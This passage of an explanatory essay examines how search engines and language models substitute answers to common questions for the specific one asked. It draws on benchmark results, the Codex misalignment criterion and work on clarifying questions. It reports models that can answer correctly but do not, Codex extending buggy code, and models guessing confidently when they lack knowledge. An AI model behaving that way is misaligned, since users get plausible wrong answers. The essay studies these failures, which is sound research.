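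Search companies update their measures, as Bing did after its bug, so assuming a fixed measure is too pessimistic. But the person in the model sees every feature before choosing the next measure, which search developers can't do if a substituted answer looks like a success in their logs.

### Whether the average is the real goal

If the designers want to satisfy as many people as possible, and the average measures that, then their proxy is fine. Someone with a rare question could still object to the result, but the dispute would be over how much weight each kind of question should get, even if both sides agreed on every measurement. In the weighted version of the example, the designers prefer scores of 9.9 and 1.1, while a critic who cares equally about both kinds of question prefers 7.1 for each.

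Whether serving the common case is misaligned depends on how misalignment is defined and whose welfare counts. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the proxy with the goal the optimiser intends, so a designer who actually wants a high average has no Goodhart problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares the proxy with the welfare of the relevant humans, but leaves open who they are. By that definition, a system can do what its designers want and still be misaligned with some of its users.

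This is a strong objection when needs conflict. Someone has to choose the results for "apple", and favouring the majority is a defensible choice. It also accurately describes what many products do, since no company promises to serve every taste equally well. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that such a policy can drive away the people it serves badly, but a designer could know that and still accept it.

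The objection is weaker when a query is clearly worded, because people with different needs then don't have to share a page of results. It also conflicts with Google's own standards, under which the piano page in the guitar example gets the lowest rating for meeting the user's need. So if Google Search made that mistake, the company could not defend the result as a choice in favour of the majority.

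The fourth step therefore follows only in some cases. Substitution is proxy misalignment when a measure counts the wrong answer as a success and the designers would reject that answer if they knew about it. If they knew about it and accepted it, their objective may be unfair, but it is not a faulty proxy for what they want.

### Advertising revenue and spam

Some users suspect that Google replaces questions nobody can make money from with similar ones that somebody can. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, raised a related concern in an early paper on their search engine. The engine's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. The Bing bug shows that search companies can have a financial incentive to give worse results, since these brought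 in 30 percent more revenue per user while the experiment lasted.

People who worked on Google Search deny that revenue influences the ranking. Moulton said he and the search team launched ranking changes that substantially reduced revenue, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* (2021). He later added that he never learned how his own quality experiments affected ad revenue, because search and ads were strictly separated. Search Engine Land's *Is Google Search getting worse?* reports that Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, likewise said the company builds its search results separately from its ads. In 2000, Google also began withholding ads from 1 percent of users to check whether ads changed how people searched. The people making these denials have a stake in the matter, but the 2020 experiment gives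 them some support, since revenue fell along with quality.

Commercial questions could crowd out others even if Google ignored revenue. Websites earn money from ads and from commissions on the products they recommend, so their owners write many more pages for people who might buy something, and design those pages to rank well. Someone who asks how a tent's fabric ages may get a list of the best tents to buy because so many people have written one.

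404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* describes a year-long German study of 7,392 product-review terms on several search engines. Most of the high-ranking reviews earned commissions from sales, and a significant number were outright spam. Google told Fortune (2024) that the study looked only at product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of search. This is a fair reply, because spam makes the most money on reviews. The results also predate recent changes to Google, which now puts its AI answers at the top and has demoted the ordinary links, according to Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026).

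The spam explanation is partly compatible with the claim about proxies. Spammers succeed by finding features that a ranking system rewards but users don't want, which is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial Goodhart effect. But if spam is the main cause, the remedy is better defences against it, and a new way of averaging over users would do little good.

### Whether better measures have solved the problem

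Search companies have known for years that clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction, and they have worked on better ones:

- *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric* describes a model that learned from people's own judgements of whether a search had satisfied them. It distinguishes clicks that satisfied the user from clicks that did not.
- Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues (2017) developed a measure for the Russian search engine Yandex that estimates how likely a person is to switch to another search engine during a session.
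- Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Success Rate*, proposed a measure of how much use a person gets from a search, because classing each search as a success or a failure is too crude.

Moulton has also said that Google tries to count extra searches and extra time as negatives. The Bing bug should therefore be less of a risk today than in 2012.

Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The result supports the idea that engagement was a bad proxy there and that developers can replace it with a different objective.

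These measures may still miss a plausible answer to a neighbouring question, because such an answer may not change what people do or how they say they feel. Human raters can catch the substitution if they read the query carefully and know the subject. Developers would still have to report scores for rare queries separately, because the overall average could improve while those scores stayed the same.

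### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Bad proxy | The same model, searching the same pages, substitutes less often after its developers train it on a different measure |
| Choice about whose needs count | Company records show that designers knew about the failures and rejected a fix because it made common searches worse |
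| Advertising revenue | The engine drifts toward the more profitable question even when it is the less common one |
| Spam | The same engine substitutes much less often on a collection of pages without spam |
| Better measures already work | Wrong answers to rare queries become less frequent after a company adopts such a measure |

Experiments show that advertising and spam can't be the only causes of substitution, though they could make it worse on the open web. In Chen and colleagues' test, DPR often confused lesser-known people with their namesakes, even though it searched only a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages, which carry no ads.

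To test the effect of revenue, researchers would need pairs of queries in which the more popular query is the less profitable one. Suppose that most people who search for a sourdough starter want to make one, and a few want to buy one. People who ask where to buy a starter should get recipes if popularity causes the substitution, while people who ask how to make one should get shops if revenue causes it. The researchers would also have to repeat the test on a collection of pages without spam, because shops that are good at getting their pages ranked would produce the same pattern as a search engine that favoured its advertisers.

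The best existing test of the bad-proxy explanation is Hashimoto and colleagues' next-word experiment, in which a different training objective made the software more satisfying for people using the minority dialect. Because that experiment concerned dialects, researchers would need a similar one for specific questions. They could train two copies of a search system on the same examples, one to reduce the average error and the other to reduce the error on rare queries, and compare them on matched pairs.

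## How to tell a wrong objective from a lack of ability

Few people outside a company can retrain its systems on a different measure. An easier test is to check whether the existing system could have given the right answer. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described this idea in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Roughly, they call a system misaligned on a task if it can do what the user wants but does something else.

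### The Codex criterion

Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. According to the Codex paper, the model is misaligned if it can output A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model that doesn't meet both conditions may still be misaligned.

A model counts as having an ability it doesn't normally show if researchers can bring it out by rewording the prompt, training the model further on far less data than it first learned from, or editing its internals, as long as the technique doesn't add the ability. A model also counts as having an ability if it can do another task that requires it.

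The OpenAI researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, some of them preceded by three worked examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code despite earlier bugs helped only a little. Codex was clearly able to write better code, since it did so after correct examples. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that it could easily learn to recognise the instruction.

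For substitution, A is the answer to the specific question and B is the answer to the more common one. If a hint, a warning or more reasoning makes the system answer the question asked, it had the ability to do so. But a warning that a riddle has been altered also reveals which kind of question it is. A tester should therefore give the same warning with both questions of a matched pair. A model that then answers both correctly can tell them apart. If it gets the altered riddle right but starts giving plain answers to genuine riddles, the warning has only changed its default type of answer.

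### A search engine, a retriever and a chatbot

Suppose a search for "lewis county non emergency number" brings up pages about 911, but the county's page comes first when the user puts "non emergency" in quotation marks, which many engines treat as a phrase that must appear. The engine has the page and can use the word "non" to find it and to tell this query from the same query without "non". The engine is therefore misaligned on this query by the Codex criterion. This is less clear if the quotation marks send the query to separate software, because the product then has an ability that its default ranker may lack.

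When a search engine changes a user's query from "causal" to "casual", exact matching would have found pages about "causal". But the word alone doesn't show whether the user mistyped it, so the correction may be a reasonable guess rather than a sign of misalignment.

A retriever that gives "cover with ring" and "cover without ring" nearly the same vector can't tell the queries apart, so it can't find the right covers. It lacks the ability, at least as it stands. The criterion allows a small amount of further training, which makes the ability harder to judge. For example, such training improved one single-vector model on the NevIR negation test but not on queries that exclude something. A latent ability to handle negation should have helped with both, so the training probably added a narrow skill.

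A chatbot that solves an altered puzzle after a warning was already able to solve it. Whether it is misaligned by the full criterion depends on how the same warning affects its answers to the original puzzle. Researchers have measured this effect in only some of their tests.

### What warnings and examples restore

Yan and colleagues did run this check. For both the familiar and the altered problems, they told models that the problems contained no errors and instructed them to follow the literal wording.

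| Model | Familiar problems, without and with the instruction | Altered problems, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1%, 86.2% | 29.9%, 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9%, 79.0% | 26.6%, 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5%, 86.1% | 22.7%, 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9%, 44.4% | 20.9%, 31.9% |

The instruction helped o1 with altered problems without hurting its performance on familiar ones, which suggests that o1 could tell some altered problems from familiar ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro improved as much on the altered problems but lost 37 points on the familiar ones. Models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

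Telling the models that the questions contained no errors did not remove most of the gap. This is evidence against the explanation that the original failures came from treating the altered detail as a typing error and answering the question the user seemed to mean.

Showing nine models the original problem and its solution also raised their scores on the altered version by an average of 5.2 points, or 12.5 points when they also got the instruction. Showing them five other altered problems with solutions raised scores by 10.3 points. o1 had the best result, rising from 29.9 to 49.4 percent with the original problem and the instruction. So on roughly a fifth of the altered problems, o1 had an ability it did not normally use. The other failures could reflect a lack of ability or hints that were too weak.

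Problems with no solution produced the largest gains. With the instruction and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 Preview's score rose from 13.1 to 58.1 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3.1 to 11.3 percent. But the example showed that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, and this comparison contained only unsolvable problems, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4.5 also began to reject problems that had solutions.

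Wu and colleagues argue that failures on their impossible tasks come from "elicitation, not competence". They took cases in which four models had pointed out the problem but done the task anyway, and asked again. When they stated the problem outright, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, each model corrected more than 90 percent of its answers. Hinting that the model should consider whether the task was feasible worked as well for two of the four.

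This is convincing for the cases the researchers retested but not very surprising, since the models had already stated the relevant fact. Such cases made up only 16.1 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers. In another 59.7 percent, the model did the task without questioning it, and the researchers did not retest those. A general instruction to check feasibility first also raised two models' scores on the whole test, but every task in the test is impossible, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent.

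On the car wash question, Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 details such as the car's model and where it was parked. These raised its score to only 30 percent, far below its score with a template that made it state the task first. The model evidently had enough information about the car and needed a prompt to connect it with the goal.

### What longer reasoning restores

Letting a model reason longer is in one way a cleaner test than giving it a hint, because the tester adds no information. But many comparisons of "thinking" and "non-thinking" models don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for example, compared o3 with GPT-4o, which differ in more than how long they reason. A better test is to switch extended reasoning on and off in the same model.

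*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 80 puzzles they had altered to make the answers trivial. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did it with 100 brainteasers, such as whether to google a fix for a dead internet connection or call the provider. Yan and colleagues had also tested two models both ways.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text problems, Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4% | 23.8% |
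| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Altered puzzles, Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Brainteasers, Tang | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |

In the 2025 tests, reasoning made little difference or made the answers worse. In one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population stays at two. A reasoning model interpreted the infertility as temporary and calculated the growing population of the famous Fibonacci puzzle. Another puzzle included the statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

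The researchers used a language model to check whether the early part of each answer reflected the stated conditions. Turning reasoning on raised the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that did so from 84.2 to 96.3 percent, but far fewer of its answers were correct. Qwen3-32B seems to have recognized the altered condition and then reasoned its way back to the familiar solution.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on 34 altered problems from a mathematics competition from 29.6 to 51.5 percent, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8 to 28.7 percent. The most effective of three reminders to follow the wording raised the altered score from 29.6 to 42.7 percent and the original score from 72.8 to 75.7 percent. The reminder's effect is better evidence that the model had an ability it wasn't using, though with so few problems the margins of error are about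 6 to 8 points. Jang and colleagues suspect that training models to reason makes them more rigid, but they did not identify which part of the training is responsible.

The gains from reasoning in Tang's 2026 test are small and uneven. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and raised it by the same amount on questions about social intent, but each category has only five questions. The paper reports ten attempts per question in one place and 300 per model in another, which would be three per question. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the English questions by 3 points, or nine correct answers if the total was 300. Translating the questions into Chinese raised its score by 6 points with reasoning off.

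Tang's questions also have no matched versions, so a wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake. Fascendini and colleagues used matched riddles in 2026 but turned extended reasoning off for every model. The effect of reasoning on substitution in recent models is therefore largely unmeasured.

### Larger models and the memo trap

The OpenAI researchers wanted a test for alignment because they were looking for problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks with this pattern, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit test questions and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them.

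Two of the tasks resemble substitution. In "memo trap", a model must end a well-known phrase with an unfamiliar word, and in "resisting correction", it must repeat a sentence exactly, including any grammatical mistakes. If a small model can copy a faulty sentence, a larger one that corrects it probably has the ability to copy it too. Memo trap results are harder to interpret, since a small model may avoid the familiar ending only because it never learned the phrase.

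*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported results for Google's PaLM model in four sizes, measured in billions of parameters. The table gives the scores, including those for "redefine", a task that gives familiar symbols or words new meanings.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Resisting correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
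| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

The trend reversed for the memo trap and resisting correction, though the largest model still scored below the smallest. It did not reverse for "redefine". Someone who had tested only the two smallest models would have predicted a steady decline on all three tasks, which would have been correct only for "redefine".

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. Most scores stayed flat or rose as the reasoning got longer, and all three models improved on the Resisting Correction task. Longer reasoning reduced accuracy on new tasks that the researchers designed. These results concern the length of reasoning, so they don't extend the PaLM curves. The contest's tasks are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that greater ability can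 at first make a familiar answer harder to override.

### How hard a tester has to try

One objection to the Codex criterion is that whether a model counts as "able" depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the ability. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 of 100 attempts when a template made it state the situation and task first. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts with one and in none of 20 with the other. A tester who had tried only the longer prompts might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

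A hint that fails to help is therefore weak evidence of inability. A successful hint can also mislead, because it may contain the answer. For example, "Remember that the car has to be at the car wash" supplies the step that the question tests. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so a few successes don't establish an ability either. Almost any system could also learn to pass with enough extra training.

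The test is more useful if the hint does not mention the altered detail, works on new questions, and does not worsen the answers to the original ones. Even then, ability is a matter of degree, so reporting that a certain instruction raised o1's score by 11 points without affecting its performance on familiar problems is more informative than calling o1 able or unable.

Unusual input might also confuse a model so much that it can't use an ability it shows elsewhere. The Codex paper calls this a robustness failure and considers it unlikely for buggy code, because public code is full of bugs. Altered riddles are rare in training text, so that argument doesn't apply to them, and the pattern of errors is better evidence. A merely confused model should make many kinds of mistakes, but most errors on altered riddles were of one kind.

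### Whether a ranker has goals

People often informally call a model aligned if it intends to do what the user wants. But a simple ranker may not intend anything. For example, saying that Navboost, Google's table of past clicks, wants clicks adds nothing to a description of how it counts them.

The OpenAI researchers had similar doubts about language models, but they still thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. That description is useful for predicting what Codex will do. For example, it implies that Codex will follow insecure code with more insecure code even if it can write secure code.

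By the same standard, it would make sense to say that a search engine aims at popular answers if it reached them in new ways after engineers blocked the old ones. Spelling correction, embeddings and clicks can each lose a distinguishing word for different reasons, and the research on them gives no evidence that fixing one causes another to bring the popular answers back. The reasoning model that dismissed the Tower of Hanoi statement as a typo comes closer to meeting the standard, because it gave a new reason to use the familiar solution. But this single example could also be an ordinary misreading.

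The two-part criterion can mostly be applied without deciding whether the system has goals. It requires only that the user prefers A, and that the system can produce A and detect when the user wants it. A simple ranker's objective belongs to the people who chose what to measure, who do have goals.

### Continuing a famous text

Another objection is that a next-word predictor is doing what its developers trained it to do when it gives the famous answer to a famous riddle. If most texts that begin like the cowboy riddle end with a horse called Sunday, that ending is the best prediction. It may be the best prediction even after the word "Monday", if most people who write that version have misremembered the riddle.

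This is a good defence of a model trained only to predict text. It was never trained to answer the user's question, so the fault lies with whoever offers it as an assistant. The defence is much weaker for chatbots, which developers train further to follow instructions. When a chatbot ignores "Monday", its answer also conflicts with that later training.

In some overshadowing errors, the model fails even at prediction. In the experiments with random tokens, the training data contained the correct continuations, and more training usually removed the errors without changing the objective.

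### When both descriptions are true

A system can be both "stupid", in the sense of lacking an ability, and misaligned. For example, a retriever may be unable to represent "without" because its developers trained it with an objective and examples that didn't penalize it for ignoring the word.

Whether a failure shows a wrong objective or a lack of ability can also depend on what counts as the system. A company may use a retriever that ignores negation, even though it has a language model that could rerank the results correctly, because running the model on every search would cost too much. The retriever can't answer the question, but the company has the ability to answer it and has chosen not to use it.

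To repair the fault, an engineer most needs to know what each part of the system can do. A better prompt can help a language model that can already solve an altered problem, but a retriever that gives two different queries the same vector needs different training or a later stage that processes the words again.

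## When a system should ask, offer alternatives, obey or report no match

A system that can't tell which question a person meant can do more than guess. It can ask, offer answers to several meanings, follow the wording literally, or report that it found no match. These responses burden different people:

| Response | Who bears the cost | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Everyone, including those whom a guess would have served | A wrong answer is expensive or hard to notice |
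| Offer alternatives | Everyone, through a longer reply | There are few meanings and each answer is short |
| Obey the wording | People who mistyped, or whose words differ from those on the best page | The user has insisted on the wording |
| Report no match | People whom a near match would have helped | A near match could pass for the right answer |

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the best interpretation has a 65 percent chance of being right, as in the earlier example with a rare word. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, answering at once costs 0.35 on average. A question that settles the matter costs every user c but prevents all the errors, so it pays when

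c < (1 − 0.65) × 1 = 0.35

If a wrong answer wastes a minute and the system's best interpretation has a 65 percent chance of being right, a clarifying question is worth asking as long as people can read and answer it in less than 21 seconds. If the chance is 95 percent, the limit is three seconds. Some questions don't reveal what the user meant, because they ask about the wrong thing or the user doesn't understand them. If a question helps only 60 percent of users and the system guesses for the rest, the 21-second limit falls to about 13 seconds.

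The limit falls much further if users can undo a wrong guess. Suppose a share n of them notice the mistake and fix it at a cost of u, while the others bear the full cost of 1. Asking then pays when

c < (1 − 0.65) × (n × u + (1 − n) × 1)

If everyone notices the substitution and a fix counts as 0.1, the limit is 0.035, or about two seconds, so the system should nearly always guess. If only half notice, the limit is 0.19, or about 12 seconds. A substituted answer often looks right, so few people may notice it even when the fix takes one click.

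If reading an extra answer takes less effort than replying to a question, a system should offer both answers instead of asking which one the user wants. With phone numbers, a reply that lists 911 for emergencies and 360-740-1105 for other matters is only one line longer, and nobody in danger has to answer a question first. Offering both doesn't work for software that books a trip, because booking two trips wouldn't be useful.

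### Experiments with clarifying questions

Language models often answer an ambiguous question as if it had only one meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this comes from how developers collect people's preferences (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). Raters usually compare single replies, and a complete answer that assumes one meaning can look better than a clarifying question that hasn't yet helped the user. Developers also tend to combine ratings by majority vote, which favours whatever most raters wanted.

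The researchers instead judged a clarifying question by the answer it led to. For each query, they had answers that different people considered correct. One model proposed several clarifying questions and a direct answer. A second model simulated each user, replying to the questions based on the answer that user expected, and the system then gave its final answer. The researchers trained the system to prefer whichever response satisfied the most users. If there was a tie, they favored the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

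They tested the method on 1,960 real Google queries, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers on average. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the system's answers that were correct with the share of the accepted answers that it found.

| How the system responds | Replies per query | F1, unambiguous queries | F1, ambiguous queries |
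|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of the question alone | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 |

Training on outcomes clearly produced better questions. But always asking raised the score almost as much for unambiguous queries, which had nothing to clarify, as for ambiguous ones (11.7 points versus 12.5). A likely reason is that GPT-4 played the users in the test and had the expected answer when it replied. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. A person who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints, so real users would probably gain less.

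The system that chose when to ask did not choose very well. In a version built on Llama 2, its choices matched people's judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. It was somewhat better at identifying queries it could safely answer directly (61.9 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for random choices).

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to longer conversations. The researchers trained a small Llama model on simulated conversations, with a reward for completing the task, a penalty for length and a bonus when another model rated the conversation as interactive. The table compares the trained model with the original model, and with the original model instructed to ask questions, by score and average number of tokens produced per conversation.

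| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, similarity to a target article | 32.2 (2,490 tokens) | 35.0 (2,180) | 36.8 (2,000) |
| Coding, tests passed | 9.3% (1,590) | 11.0% (1,510) | 13.0% (1,310) |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% (3,400) | 12.5% (2,900) | 16.5% (2,370) |

The trained model scored higher and wrote less on all three tasks. Telling the original model to ask questions also helped, but it then sometimes asked unnecessarily. On the writing task, the trained model's interactivity rating was 92 out of 100, compared with 46 for the original model and 62 for the model told to ask questions. These ratings are weaker evidence because the training rewarded high ratings of that kind.

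Wu and colleagues also had 201 paid workers write documents with different assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. So a good question can save more time than it takes in a long task. It is less likely to save time when someone is looking up a phone number, because even a wrong answer wastes little time if the person notices it.

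Clarifying questions also only partly solve substitution, because the system must first detect another meaning. A search engine that has dropped "non" from the Lewis County query has no basis for asking. If it has kept the word, asking "Do you want the emergency number?" makes people repeat what they have already typed.

### Visible corrections and exact matching

Search engines have an easier way to handle doubtful spelling. With "Did you mean", the engine searches for the words as typed and links to its correction. With "Showing results for", it searches for the correction and links to the original. In the earlier example, two thirds of the people who typed "causal" meant "casual". Replacing the word means one third of them have to click instead of two thirds, so it is the better default if everyone notices the message.

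A visible message matters more when users might not notice the substitution. Someone who wanted causal inference will surely notice a page of casual shirts, but someone who wanted a dentist called Smyth may not notice a page of dentists called Smith. According to Google's help pages, a result may by default contain only some of the user's terms, or related ones, such as "running" in a search for jogging shoes. Google also has a panel that explains individual results and shows which terms appear in them, but users have to open it, and they have little reason to if the result looks right.

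Users can also insist on their wording. When they put a phrase in quotation marks, Google will "only show pages that contain those exact words or phrases", according to Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes*. Users may not be able to confirm this, though. The blog post *Google Searches With Quotes* (2022) quotes the company as saying that the matching text is sometimes in a part of the page that isn't readily visible. Google's Verbatim setting, which users can choose after a search, instead turns off changes to the query such as synonyms and spelling correction.

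Other controls look like commands but seem to work more like hints, such as YouTube's "Not interested" button and, if the complaints about it are right, the minus sign in Google Shopping. Such a control can be worse than none, because people stop checking for what they think they have excluded.

Even when a search system strictly obeys an operator, it matches words rather than meaning. A search for phone covers that includes "without ring" in quotation marks leaves out covers that sellers call "ringless", and it can return a page that says a cover is "not available without ring". Quotation marks work best for names and fixed phrases, where the user wants that exact wording.

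### When literal obedience fails

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with. A system aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do, while one aligned with expressed intentions does what the user means. A system could also be aligned with revealed preferences, which are what people's behavior suggests they prefer. Gabriel illustrates the danger of excessive literalism with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.

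In a search for "vegan cake", an engine that followed instructions would return pages containing both words, including a page on why a baker gave up vegan cake. One that followed intentions would return recipes without animal products, even if they said "plant-based" instead of "vegan". One that followed revealed preferences would return whatever people clicked on, which in the earlier example was a recipe with eggs.

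A system is therefore wrong to follow a query literally when the wording doesn't match the user's purpose and the system has good evidence of that purpose. The typo in "www.netflix.coom" is an easy example. But Gabriel's distinction counts just as much against substitution. A system can't justify dropping "non" from the Lewis County query by appealing to the user's intention, because that word is the best evidence of what the user intended.

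Clicks are a worse guide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a click may not benefit the person who makes it, and that preferences can be misinformed or can adapt to what is available. For example, a person's preference is misinformed if they open the recipe without noticing the eggs, and adaptive if they have stopped typing "without nuts" because it never worked.

Even a user's intentions can be irrational or misinformed, as *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes in its summary of Gabriel's categories. Someone might look for the non-emergency line without realising that the situation is dangerous, so a good reply would also include the county's advice to dial 911 if in doubt.

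### Reporting that nothing matches

Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise. In 2022 Google said its search engine had responded to "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" by highlighting the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which answers a much more common question. Google said it had trained its systems to detect such false premises better and had reduced highlighted answers in these cases by 40 percent.

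Google has also used warnings above the ordinary results. Search Engine Journal reports that Google tells users there aren't any great matches for their search when it can't match the query with relevant results, sometimes because the information isn't on the web. In 2022 Google added a warning for searches where it has little confidence in the overall quality of the results. Google's *Reliable results on Search* gives the wording as "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search."

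The 2022 warning leaves the results on the page below it, so it inconveniences users little. A shop could do the same for "boys pink snow shoes" by saying it has no pink ones and then showing other colours. That is more useful than an empty page and more honest than ignoring "pink" without telling the customer.

Google rarely showed such warnings. In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, 2025). About 1 percent of the queries got any warning, and at least 97.9 percent of those warnings were about poor matches. The low-quality warning appeared for 0.021 percent of queries in the first round, 0.015 percent in the second and none in the third.

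The results had hardly improved. The average quality score of the websites rose from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many queries that had lost their warning still returned poor sites. The researchers therefore suspect that Google had dropped the low-quality warning. Even while the warning was still appearing, an average of 3.2 percent of the queries that had it at one check had lost it about four hours later. It never appeared on queries with advanced operators, such as one that limits a search to a single website, even if that website was very unreliable.

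The queries came from posts urging people to search for something, so they aren't typical of what people type. The study also measured the quality of websites and didn't check whether the results answered the question. A warning about poor matches could help with substitution, and long queries were the most likely to get one. But an embedding system that has lost the word "non" will find pages about 911 that match very well, so the user would get no warning.

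### How often language models guess

A language model can report no match by saying that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

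wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

One measure is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Another, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. To maximize the net score, a model should answer when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. If each wrong answer cancelled three correct ones, it should answer only when that chance is above 75 percent. If only correct answers counted, it should always guess.

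Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported large differences between leading models. The table shows the reported figures and the shares of wrong answers calculated from them. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of correct answers is also calculated.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
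| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |

Opus gives more correct answers than Argon but also about eight times as many wrong ones, which leaves it slightly ahead on the net score. If each wrong answer cancelled two correct ones, Argon would lead by about 44 to 31. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as does whether a system should ask.

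In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the guessing rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. That implies it answers about 12 percent wrong, so it also guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. The best models have still improved a lot since the test came out in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leaders scored only slightly above zero.

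Models can guess less often without knowing much more. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate fell from 92 percent in an earlier OpenAI model to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Gemini 4 Carbon figure in the table is for high reasoning effort. At medium effort the same model guessed only 4 percent of the time, so a high rate doesn't show that a model is unable to decline. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 percent, so a low rate isn't evidence of much knowledge.

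The test doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers are substitutions, and making a model readier to decline may do little to prevent substitutions. If a model overlooks "singer" in a question about famous North Koreans, it can answer the rest of the question with confidence. It would decline only if it detected that the answer doesn't fit the whole question.

### What different scores hide

Even a separate score for tail queries may not show whether any of these responses help people with rare requests. Most tail queries may be common requests phrased in unusual ways, and their results can hide the results for rare requests.

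Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. Of these, 700 are frequent queries, 270 use rare words to ask for something common, and 30 ask for something uncommon. An update improves spelling correction and synonyms but also overrides more of the words that make a request specific. Accuracy stays at 95 percent for frequent queries and rises from 80 to 90 percent for common requests in rare words, but falls from 20 to 10 percent for uncommon requests.

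| Queries in the score | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| The 300 tail queries | 74% | 82% |
| The 30 uncommon requests | 20% | 10% |

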